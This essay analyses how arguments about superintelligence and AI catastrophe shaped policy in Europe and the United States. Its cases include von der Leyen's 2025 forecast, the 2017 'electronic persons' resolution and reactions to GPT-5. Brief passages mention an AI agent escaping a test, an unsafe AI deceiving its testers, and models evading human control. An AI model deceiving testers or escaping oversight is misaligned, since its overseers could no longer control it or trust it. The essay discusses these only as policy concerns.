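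The best evidence on Congress is what members say in public. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counts 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously, or 42 per cent of the Senate and about 28 per cent of the House. Anthropic's Claude did the first round of grading, and Amram checked nearly all the senators but far fewer of the House members. The project builds on Zephaniah Roe's *What Washington Says About AGI*, which also used AI models to find and score statements and warns that such summaries are subjective and noisy. Public statements may also reflect what politicians think voters want to hear.

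None of these surveys shows why respondents hold their beliefs. A senator may fear superintelligence because they read *AI 2027* as a prophecy, or because they carefully read the investigators' report on the Hugging Face attack. To find out whether a fallacy is responsible, researchers would have to ask respondents for their reasons as well as their conclusions, and then ask whether they would still hold the belief if a particular reason turned out to be wrong.

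A British campaign shows all three links, though it had no control group. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024 and asking them to support a public statement. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* records 140 first briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and the rest only with their staff. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* follows the campaign up to an amendment that would require the government to report on AI emergencies and consider superintelligence as a possible cause. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment, including some who had signed the statement.

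ControlAI also drafted a bill against superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back the bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

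The briefings probably helped, since it is hard to see who else would have drafted the bill. But parliamentarians who agree to a meeting about extinction may have been worried already. To measure its effect, the campaign could list 200 members it has not yet met, invite a random half now and the other half in six months, and compare what the two groups say and sign in the meantime. This would not test whether the arguments in the briefings are sound.

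In September 2026, dozens of members of Congress promoted proposals on AI in the days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that spread widely online. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* quotes a policy adviser who called the warning a wake-up call, but also reports little sign that Congress would pass a law. Some senators were responding to the Hugging Face attack the same week, so nobody can separate the effect of Coxon's warning from that of the attack.

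Believing that AI is dangerous may also have little effect on people's political priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. If legislators are at all similar, the number who worry about AI will be much higher than the number who act on it.

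### Do fears of superintelligence crowd out present harms?

Many critics think that talk of superintelligence already affects policy, by drawing attention away from the harm AI does now. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in words that *Big bang, low bar* quotes. A House of Lords committee took a similar view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The argument is roughly:

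1. Legislators have a fixed amount of attention for AI.
2. Any time they spend on superintelligence therefore comes out of the time for present harms, such as biased software and deepfake pornography.
3. Present harms are real, while superintelligence is speculative.
4. Therefore legislators should stop discussing superintelligence.

Premise 1 may be false. Suppose a committee holds 4 hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. Alarm about superintelligence then leads it to hold 10, with 5 on present harms and 5 on superintelligence. The share about present harms has fallen from 100 to 50 per cent, but the number has risen from 4 to 5. If the committee had kept to 4 hearings and split them equally, the share would also have fallen to 50 per cent, but the number would have fallen to 2. Critics who cite only the share therefore can't tell whether present harms are getting more hearings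 or fewer.

Step 4 does not follow even if the amount of attention is fixed. A speculative danger can deserve some of that attention if it is large enough, just as a health ministry plans for new pandemics while treating current patients. People who fear extinction make the opposite mistake when they dismiss biased software as trivial by comparison. Some laws also address both kinds of harm. A duty to report serious incidents could cover both a hiring program that rejects qualified women and an AI agent that escapes from a test.

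*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a causal version of the argument premise by premise. In this version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, among other effects, and these distract from real harms. One objection is that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Another is that hype needn't distract anyone, since a technology that everyone is talking about may attract more scrutiny. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could divert attention from current harms.

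The critics are right that vivid stories have an advantage. An academic quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* says that books about superintelligence make the subject very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. Experiments can examine whether concern about superintelligence displaces other concerns.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

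As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest distraction, as the existential headlines in the second experiment lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, so three or four would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed significance. The third experiment, which was larger, found a slight rise that was also compatible with no effect. Distraction of this kind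 is probably either absent or too small and irregular to detect after one set of headlines.

This is good evidence against the claim that people who start to fear extinction stop caring about bias or misinformation, but much weaker evidence about legislatures. The main results come from separate ratings, so participants can give every risk the highest score, while a legislative committee has limited time and must choose which risks to discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

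Public opinion could still reach the agenda indirectly. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators respond to their constituents and to national politicians, and more strongly to politically engaged partisans. The average participant in an online experiment may therefore be the wrong person to study. A more direct test would count hearings, bills and research grants on each subject before and after a surge of concern about superintelligence, and compare them with those in a legislature that had no such surge.

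Legislators' actions so far don't clearly fit the claim that fear of superintelligence distracts them from present harms. At a House roundtable in April 2026, members asked about government workers putting sensitive data into chatbots and about AI-generated pornography, and they also voiced fears of destruction, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). This was only one meeting, but members discussed both subjects. Truthout argued that autumn that the real threat lies in the systems companies are already deploying. Yet it attributes Congress's failure to regulate them to fear of losing ground to China, not to fear of superintelligence.

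### Does the wording matter?

Critics of anthropomorphism often assume that describing AI in human terms changes what people think about it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or neutral language. For example, people given the human-like version read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while those given the neutral version read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions on topics including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it will replace workers.

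The researchers reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the Bayes factors favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. So the wording mattered much less than critics had feared, at least right after one reading.

Another group of 97 people read articles warning of severe dangers from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative. They also had less confidence in safety testing, a result about 37 times more likely if their views had changed than if they had not. The evidence on whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive, though this might seem the worry such articles would affect most. The safety-testing result is less certain than the figure suggests, because participants answered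 different questions before and after reading, and everyone got them in the same order.

Hou and colleagues conclude that people may be more sensitive to what a text says than to its style. This helps in interpreting words such as "rogue" and "misconfigured" in reports of an AI incident. The words differ in tone, but they also make different claims about the cause. An official who reacts differently to them may be responding reasonably to different information, even if that information is wrong.

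People's metaphors for AI correlate with their attitudes toward it. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng and Niederhoffer, 2025) collected over 12,000 responses from Americans asked for a metaphor for AI. The metaphors, together with how human-like, warm and competent they made AI seem, accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in trust and 18 per cent of the variation in willingness to use it. But someone who already distrusts AI may call it a thief for that reason, so changing the metaphor might not change the distrust.

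Policy researchers often compare AI with nuclear weapons and nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) calls this comparison particularly common and influential, and finds that writers often use it in ways that don't require the two technologies to be alike, for instance to show which nuclear policies would not work for AI. Because the paper is a review of what people have written, it can't show how much the comparison affects the officials who read it.

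None of these three studies measured whether different wording changes support for regulation. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI governance in their second experiment, but their article is mainly about how people rate the risks. An experiment could test this cheaply by describing one incident in two ways, with the same stated cause, and asking legislative staff which of several bills they would recommend.

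### Correcting errors that experts still dispute

In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), a follow-up to his paper on doubt as a political tool, Baum argues that preventing misinformation is usually better than correcting it, because corrections don't erase the original from memory. In early experiments, people read a story in which volatile chemicals caused a fire, then learned that there had been no chemicals. They accepted the correction when asked about it, but still blamed the chemicals when they explained the fire.

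His first proposal is to educate the scholars, celebrities and journalists whom others listen to. He admits that they are busy and hard to reach, and may already believe the misinformation. His other proposals include ensuring that false statements hurt a speaker's reputation, warning audiences in advance, and building agreement among experts. The staffer experiment suggests educating legislative staff too, since they are easier to reach than celebrities and legislators seem to trust them.

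An experiment with state legislators gives some support to the idea about reputation. In 2012 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler studied about 1,200 legislators, some of whom received letters warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations and their chances of re-election. Fact-checkers and others were less likely to publicly question the accuracy of legislators who received the letters. However, few legislators in any group had their accuracy questioned, and fact-checkers need statements that they can show to be false.

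Advance warnings can also help. In a 2017 experiment on climate change, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. This raised participants' estimates of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. Showing them a misleading petition as well wiped out the gain, but about two-thirds of it remained when a detailed warning explained beforehand why the petition was misleading.

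That method relied on a consensus, and there isn't one about superintelligence. Baum accepts this, and distinguishes claims that are clearly false from claims that may turn out to be false. As an example of a clearly false claim, he cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build AGI, when dozens of projects were, including one at Pinker's own university. An example of the second kind concerns whether an unsafe AI would reveal that it was unsafe during testing, before it became clever enough to deceive its testers. Bostrom fears that it would not, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks it would. At most one of them is right about any given system, but a campaign that called either view misinformation today would be taking sides in an open debate.

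Researchers disagree about how to measure expert opinion on AI risk. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5 per cent or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who fear existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others refused for the same reason, the survey would overstate how worried researchers are.

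*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. If learning about AI safety makes people more concerned, more education would correct a mistake. But if the pattern exists only because people who are already concerned choose the field, a course that teaches officials to think like safety researchers might just pass on those people's opinions.

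It is safer to correct claims that people can check, such as the claim that a ten-hour time horizon means ten hours of reliable work, or that a bill covers only machines smarter than any person. Teachers can also explain faulty forms of argument without saying whether superintelligence is near. But they should test whether students get better at telling good arguments from bad ones, because a course on fallacies can easily teach people to reject all arguments.

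Suppose that before such a course, officials accept 60 per cent of sound arguments and 50 per cent of faulty ones. If they afterwards accept 58 per cent of the sound arguments and 30 per cent of the faulty ones, the course has worked. If they accept only 40 per cent of the sound arguments and 30 per cent of the faulty ones, they have become harder to persuade but no better at telling sound arguments from faulty ones. The test should include faulty arguments from both enthusiasts and sceptics, or officials could score well by distrusting one side.

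## Policy statements traced back to their arguments

Experiments measure how people respond to arguments on average. Finding out whether a particular faulty argument changed a particular policy requires tracing the policy back through speeches, drafts and disclosures. Five cases from Europe and the United States have left enough of a record to attempt this. For each, we ask what the argument was, where it came from, whether it was faulty, and whether it changed a decision.

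It is hardest to show that an argument changed a decision, because politicians often decide first and look for arguments afterwards. The argument should at least have come before the decision, and policymakers should have given it as a reason. Ideally, there would also be signs that they would have decided differently without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the policy had enough other support to go ahead anyway.

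### "Already next year"

On 20 May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen addressed a conference on the European Union's next long-term budget. She complained that negotiators had committed 90 per cent of the current budget in advance and that less than 4 per cent of it was flexible (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). She said nobody knew what Europe would face next, and gave AI as her first example. When the EU negotiated the current budget, she said, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year."

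Her argument was roughly:

1. Around 2020, people expected AI to approach human reasoning in about 2050.
2. They now expect it to do so in 2026.
3. So nobody can say today where technology will be when the next budget ends in 2034.
4. Therefore the next budget should commit less money in advance.

The scientists who later objected focused on step 2, but the argument hardly depends on it. Step 3 requires only that expectations can change greatly in a few years. If the new date proved badly wrong, that would be one more sign that nobody can predict AI. Step 4 also had support elsewhere in the speech, where von der Leyen mentioned floods, an earthquake, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

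Steps 1 and 2 probably make the mistake of comparing different kinds of forecaster. AI researchers typically give dates around 2050 in surveys, while company executives typically say "next year". In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. The forecast had moved by 13 years, not 24, and the event was still two decades away. "Approaching human reasoning" is a much lower standard than outperforming people at everything, so the survey doesn't refute step 2. But a speaker who wants to show how far expert opinion has moved should compare answers that the same group gave to the same question at different times.

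Von der Leyen had been more careful in February. In the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* in Paris, she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. Her statement was accurate, since several executives were publicly predicting this. In May she said "we expect" instead, which made other people's forecast sound like the Commission's own.

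### Where the forecast came from

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the sentence. Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the group's freedom of information request eventually produced a list of sources and quotations. The list included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

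The Commission apparently also cited a fourth person, Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) reports this citation, along with the Commission's statement that it had drawn on its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature. The other three people it named run companies that gain from high expectations of AI. Their testimony deserves some weight, but the Commission could easily have cited a survey of researchers as well.

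The disclosure may not show what von der Leyen's speechwriters had read. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, the ICCL found that at least one link in the Commission's reply had come from ChatGPT, and it complained to the European Ombudsman. The Commission answered that its staff use AI daily, always with human oversight. The ICCL's complaint was about transparency, but the link could also mean that someone asked a chatbot for supporting quotations after the request arrived. In that case, the executives' statements were found afterwards to justify the sentence and were not its source. Dated drafts of the speech would settle this.

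On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract her statement, evaluate companies' marketing claims diligently and seek impartial scientific evidence. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported 73 signatories, and within a week there were more than 200.

The Commission's spokesperson replied that it "is not predicting human-level AI next year", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson said that progress had been faster than older forecasts suggested, and that planners should prepare for different scenarios instead of guessing the future. This is a better argument than the one in the speech, and it doesn't depend on a date. The reply is also technically consistent with the speech, since approaching human reasoning is not the same as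 reaching it. But von der Leyen had said that "we expect this to happen" and described only one scenario, which people preparing for several don't usually do.

### From the speech to the budget

The Commission proposed its budget for 2028 to 2034 on 16 July 2025, eight weeks after the speech. Von der Leyen described it in her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget* as a €2 trillion budget that would be "more strategic, more flexible, more transparent". According to Euronews (2025), it would cut the number of programmes from 52 to 16 and leave part of the money unallocated.

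The Commission proposed what she had argued for in May, but the AI forecast probably had little to do with it. Only two sentences of the May speech were about AI, and its case for flexibility was complete without them. When she defended the proposal in July, she talked about how hard it had been to find money quickly in one emergency after another. Euronews listed sabotage and Donald Trump's tariffs among the recent shocks. The plans for a European Competitiveness Fund include AI alongside space, defence and biotechnology, but subsidising an industry doesn't require a belief in human-level AI.

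The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, published on 9 April 2025, is a more promising place to look. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), Kris Shrishak and Abeba Birhane, who both signed the letter, quote the Commission's expectation that the next generation of models will bring a leap in capabilities "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The plan also includes "gigafactories", very large computing centres where researchers and companies could train AI models. Capacity's *Inside Brussels’ blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU* describes them as capable of supporting models that edge towards AGI. The expectation about AGI therefore appears close to a proposal to spend a great deal of money.

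The plan came out six weeks before the budget speech, so the speech can't have caused it, though the same forecasts could have influenced both. Von der Leyen had already announced the gigafactories in Paris in February, along with a goal of raising €200 billion for AI investment, of which industry and investors had pledged €150 billion. The reasons she gave there were competitiveness, access to computing power for European companies, and the example of the CERN physics laboratory. A government that expected AI to remain a useful but ordinary technology might want the same computing centres, though perhaps smaller ones. The AGI forecast is more likely to have changed the size of the gigafactories than any other decision, and internal papers comparing several sizes would show whether it did.

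### Did 2026 prove her right?

Von der Leyen's forecast could have come true despite its poor support. Whether it did is hard to judge because "approach" sets no threshold, and any progress towards a goal counts as approaching it.

If she meant that AI would come close to people on many reasoning tests, she was right, since by 2026 the best models were probably ahead of the average person even on abstract puzzles. But the evidence is against her if she meant that AI would reason as dependably as a competent colleague, because the leading models still fell short when Epoch AI tested them on its staff's work.

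The executives do not deserve much more trust. Suppose a minister thinks it equally likely that they understand how fast AI is improving and that they exaggerate. If a forecast like this one comes true 80 per cent of the time when they understand and 40 per cent of the time when they exaggerate, its success should raise her confidence in them from 50 to 67 per cent. But a forecast as vague as "approach human reasoning" might come true 70 per cent of the time even if they exaggerate, in which case her confidence should rise only to 53 per cent.

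European policy in 2026 seems to have responded more to what AI systems could already do than to forecasts. In June the US authorities made Anthropic block access to its latest models on grounds of national security. Hürriyet Daily News reports that von der Leyen then urged the United States to be a strong partner in AI, because the two rely on each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems. The concern was over Anthropic's Mythos, which the company and its partners say can find unknown software security flaws and combine them without human help. In July the Commission set up a team of 38 officials in response to the growing risks from AI (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

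### The critics' own claims

The signatories were right that a Commission president should have better support for a forecast than quotations from salesmen, but several of their own claims, and several made on their behalf, are no better supported.

Critics called von der Leyen's statement "unscientific and inaccurate", in a passage quoted by the blogger peberanek in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*. "Unscientific" fairly describes how the Commission supported the statement, but calling it inaccurate in November 2025 was itself a prediction, because the year in question had not begun. The critics also objected that the executives' statements rested on profit and ideology "rather than empirical evidence and formal proof". No technology forecast has a formal proof, including the forecast that AI will not approach human reasoning.

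CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* says the letter stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. By then, METR had published its time horizons, and AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. One can argue that neither is a good guide to reasoning in general, but both are some evidence for those predictions.

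The signatories name Amodei, Huang and Altman as the Commission's sources but leave out Bengio. If L'Indipendente's account is right, he was the only person on the list they could not describe as a technology executive. Naming him would not have made the forecast well-founded, but readers of the letter could have better judged how one-sided the list was.

The claim also became stronger as people repeated it, which made it easier to ridicule. Von der Leyen said that AI would "approach" human reasoning. MLex's summary uses "reach", as does Jason Walsh's (2025) column *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that’s a problem*, which also includes the question "Superintelligent AI? Really?" According to Combs's headline, she commented on superintelligence. Shrishak and Birhane write that she echoed claims about "AGI" and "superintelligence", but neither word appears in the speech.

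The critics' case is weakest on consequences. Shrishak and Birhane warn that speculation about AGI has direct costs for taxpayers. They cite the Commission's own text-generating tool (about €7 million over three years), nearly €200 million in cloud contracts between 2020 and 2024, and the 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity that data centres used in 2024. The cloud contracts and the electricity use came before the speech. People also use data centres for film streaming, banking and email, so high electricity use doesn't show that anyone believed in AGI. These may all be poor uses of money or power, but to blame them on the forecast, the critics would need to identify a decision that somebody made because of it. The closest they come is the passage in the AI Continent plan.

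The letter may have had little influence. Its signatories wanted the European Commission to have independent scientific advice, and the Commission now lists Bengio among the members of a scientific panel on AI. But the AI Act had already required such a panel in 2024, more than a year before the letter was signed.

### Electronic persons

Eight years earlier, the European Parliament had asked the Commission for laws on robots. Its resolution of 16 February 2017, which the Luxembourg MEP Mady Delvaux had drafted, passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. It opens with Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and playwright Karel Čapek's robots. The Parliament also asked the Commission to consider several ways of paying for damage done by robots. One option, for the long run, was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons".

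The argument for this idea had nothing to do with monsters:

1. A robot that learns may act in ways that neither its maker nor its owner could foresee.
2. A court may then find that nobody was at fault.
3. The victim would receive no compensation.
4. Therefore the law might treat the robot itself as responsible for the damage.

Steps 1 to 3 describe a real problem, though strict liability, which makes a producer pay without proof of fault, already solves part of it. Step 4 needs a further premise about who can pay. Suppose a robot causes €200,000 of damage and has its own fund of €50,000. If the robot alone is liable, the victim loses €150,000, and the manufacturer may have escaped a claim it could have paid. If the law makes the manufacturer or an insurer cover the rest, the robot's legal status adds very little. The Parliament itself had listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund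 among the alternatives.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission. They argued that no existing model of legal personality would fit a robot, because a robot can't hold human rights and, unlike a company or a trust, has no people behind it who act on its behalf. They also wrote that the proposal overestimated what robots could do, and blamed a perception "distorted by Science-Fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements".

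The legal objection is strong, although supporters could reply that they wanted only a bookkeeping device, like a limited company. The remark about science fiction is weaker, because the argument for electronic persons doesn't depend on the Frankenstein passage, which is a literary flourish at the start of a long document. The MEPs also wrote that a robot's autonomy is purely technological, so they weren't obviously confusing a machine that acts without supervision with one that has a will of its own.

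Members of the Parliament softened the resolution's warning about superintelligence in committee. Delvaux's draft of May 2016 warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades, and that this could threaten humanity's control of its own destiny and even its survival. The adopted version says only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

The argument influenced one paragraph of the resolution, which was a request without legal force because only the Commission can propose EU laws. The Commission declined to turn the idea into law. Its AI strategy, published in the same month as the experts' letter, did not include electronic persons, though the letter came too late to have shaped much of the strategy. In 2019 the Commission's own expert group urged policymakers not to give AI systems legal personality, partly because it might encourage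 people to avoid responsibility. The Parliament abandoned the idea in October 2020, when it said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

### Little impact on current policy

In October 2016 a committee of President Obama's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Most of it is about matters such as self-driving cars, fairness and jobs. On superintelligence, the committee judged that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It gave two reasons, which make a better argument than the conclusion might suggest:

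1. Experts agree that general AI is at least decades away.
2. The government should adopt almost the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears are justified.
3. Therefore the fears should have little influence on policy now.

The committee said the best way to prepare for distant risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety risks already visible, and to fund research on longer-term ones. If premise 2 is true, the conclusion follows even if premise 1 is false, because the policy would be the same in either case.

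Premise 2 is plausible for some policies, such as better computer security, which helps against both ordinary criminals and a runaway AI. It is less plausible for others. A government that took the fears seriously might want developers to report their largest training runs, or might set up a laboratory to test whether people can control advanced systems. Neither would have had much point in 2016 if the fears were groundless. The committee didn't go through such policies one by one, so its claim that the right policies were nearly identical either way was only an assertion.

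Premise 1 overstated how much experts agreed. A footnote in the document gives a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away. In a 2012–2013 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2040, but also a 10 per cent chance by 2022. The survey included many people with a special interest in AGI, so its dates may have been too early. Still, "probably decades away" and "a one in ten chance within ten years" can describe the same opinion, and a government that needs ten years to prepare should pay attention to the second.

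To guard against being wrong, the committee recommended that officials watch for milestones in AI and report on them regularly to senior leaders, and that industry keep the government informed of its progress. Telling officials "not yet" and what to look out for is much better advice than telling them "never".

It is very hard to tell whether the judgement changed anything, because it was a recommendation not to act, and inaction rarely leaves a record. The clearest evidence would be a proposal on superintelligence that officials dropped because of it. But few people in government were making such proposals in 2016, so there may have been nothing to drop. Obama left office three months after the judgement, which didn't bind his successors. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on their largest models, and his definition of a dangerous model included any that could evade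 human control through deception. By then ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been released, and these were probably milestones of the kind the committee had in mind.

### GPT-5 as proof

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users found it disappointing. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proven wrong. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote two days after the launch that the "doomer" stories had been mistaken. In those stories, he said, the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He said that the best models instead performed about equally well and kept overtaking each other.

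Sacks's argument is the more careful of the two:

1. If AI were about to take off rapidly, one model would be pulling away from the others.
2. No model is pulling away.
3. Therefore a rapid take-off is not happening.

This is a valid argument about the present. Premise 2 was true in August 2025, and the top position on Epoch AI's index kept changing hands well into 2026. But most of the forecasts Sacks was attacking placed the take-off later. In *AI 2027*, for instance, the leading company's rivals are only months behind it until AI systems take over much of the research. That scenario predicted close competition in 2025, so the competition couldn't refute it. Sacks's argument was a fair answer to anyone who had claimed that the take-off was already under way.

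Krishnan's claim was much stronger, and a single product launch couldn't support it, especially when people had been expecting a leap. OpenAI had also designed GPT-5 to serve hundreds of millions of people at a reasonable cost, so it may not have been the most capable system the company could build.

The word "proven" became harder to defend over the following months. Six months later, METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was more than three times GPT-5's, though with a wide margin of error. Krishnan's underlying view may still be right, since someone with a demanding definition of AGI can say that it wasn't imminent in August 2025 and still isn't. He would need to support that with evidence about what the systems can't do.

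The timing is evidence against a large effect on policy. The White House published its AI Action Plan, which favours rapid development and light regulation, on 23 July 2025, two weeks before GPT-5 came out. Nvidia had announced earlier that month that the government would let it resume sales of its H20 chips to China. In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200. A belief that AGI was far off would make such sales seem less dangerous, so it may have helped the case for them. But the usual public argument was that American companies should not lose their customers to Huawei, and Sacks had been making that argument before August.

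GPT-5's reception seems to have given these officials a new argument for policies they already supported. Their view of AGI also did not stop the government from acting on a specific danger in June 2026, when Anthropic had to block access to its latest models.

### "Maybe a year"

By late 2026, the people pressing Washington to act thought the danger was close. Geoffrey Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. After the November midterms, Alexandr Wang of Meta posted that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity's choices over the next year would have great consequences. Common Dreams reports that politicians quickly took up these warnings. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote the same day that action "can't wait until 2027" and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

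Hinton's deadline could mean that after a year, AI will be too capable to control, the companies will be too powerful to regulate, or dangerous systems will have spread too widely to recall. Each interpretation needs different evidence and calls for a different law. The deadline is also hard to test. If a year passes without a disaster, sceptics will say he was wrong, but people may not notice a missed opportunity at the time. Hinton could make the claim much more useful by naming something that Congress can do in 2026 but not in 2028.

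Senator Bernie Sanders put the case for a ban as a question. If leading scientists fear that AI could escape human control with catastrophic results, he asked, "shouldn't we do everything in our power to prevent it?" As an argument, this becomes:

1. Some leading scientists think AI could escape human control, with catastrophic results.
2. We should do everything in our power to prevent a catastrophe that leading scientists fear.
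3. A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development are in our power.
4. Therefore we should adopt them.

Premise 1 is true, and Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Premise 2 is too strong. Scientists also fear engineered pandemics, and nobody proposes to close every biology laboratory. A measure should be judged by how much it reduces the risk and by its drawbacks. Suppose the risk is 15 per cent. If an American ban lowered it only to 13 per cent because other countries carried on, and an international agreement lowered it to 5 per cent, the agreement would reduce the risk five times as much. An American ban might even raise the risk if it left the lead to a more reckless country. The argument is missing the premise that a ban would work, which supporters of a ban have started to defend. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety company,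 wants the pause to be global and points out that China is worried too.

Parts of Sanders and Casar's bill depend on different premises. Besides the ban, it would pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and would create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. The agency could be useful even if superintelligence were 30 years away, but the pause makes sense only if the danger might arrive before the rules are in place.

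Wang's post gave the campaign striking testimony, but he didn't endorse its conclusion. He wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path" and rejected the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. The statistician Will Fithian noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or governments should intervene. That isn't a reason to dismiss the warning, because a company that stopped alone might fall behind without making anyone safer, and Wang could sincerely want a general slowdown while carrying on. But a legislator who quotes him in support of a ban should mention that he didn't ask for one.

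Trump had already refused a pause. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, days after saying the United States was not going to put on the brakes. The most common argument for refusing is that China would otherwise build superintelligence first. This argument has the same gaps as the one for a Manhattan-style programme, because it assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will stay in control of it. The refusal could have a sounder basis, for example that nobody could verify a pause in China, but then the government should be looking for ways to verify one.

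There is good evidence that the warnings influenced what politicians said, since Ansari responded to Wang's post within hours and Sanders cited Hinton by name. The evidence that they changed anyone's position is much weaker. Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill in September, before the post. Trump had opposed restrictions since his first week back in office, and the White House Accord he signed in September was only voluntary. Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. If members who declined to sponsor it in September sign up in the new year and give the warnings as their reason, the evidence that the warnings changed positions will be much stronger.

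### The five cases compared

In this table, "weak" means that the argument fits the decision, but the decision-makers had other sufficient reasons or had already made up their minds.

| Case | Main fault in the argument | What happened | Evidence that it changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen's budget speech, 2025 | Probably compared researchers' old forecasts with executives' new ones | The Commission proposed a more flexible budget and mainly cited crises | Weak for the budget; somewhat better for the size of the AI gigafactories |
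| European Parliament's robotics resolution, 2017 | Did not explain where an "electronic person" would get the money to pay its victims | The Commission did not take up the idea, and the Parliament dropped it in 2020 | Good for one paragraph of the resolution; none for any law |
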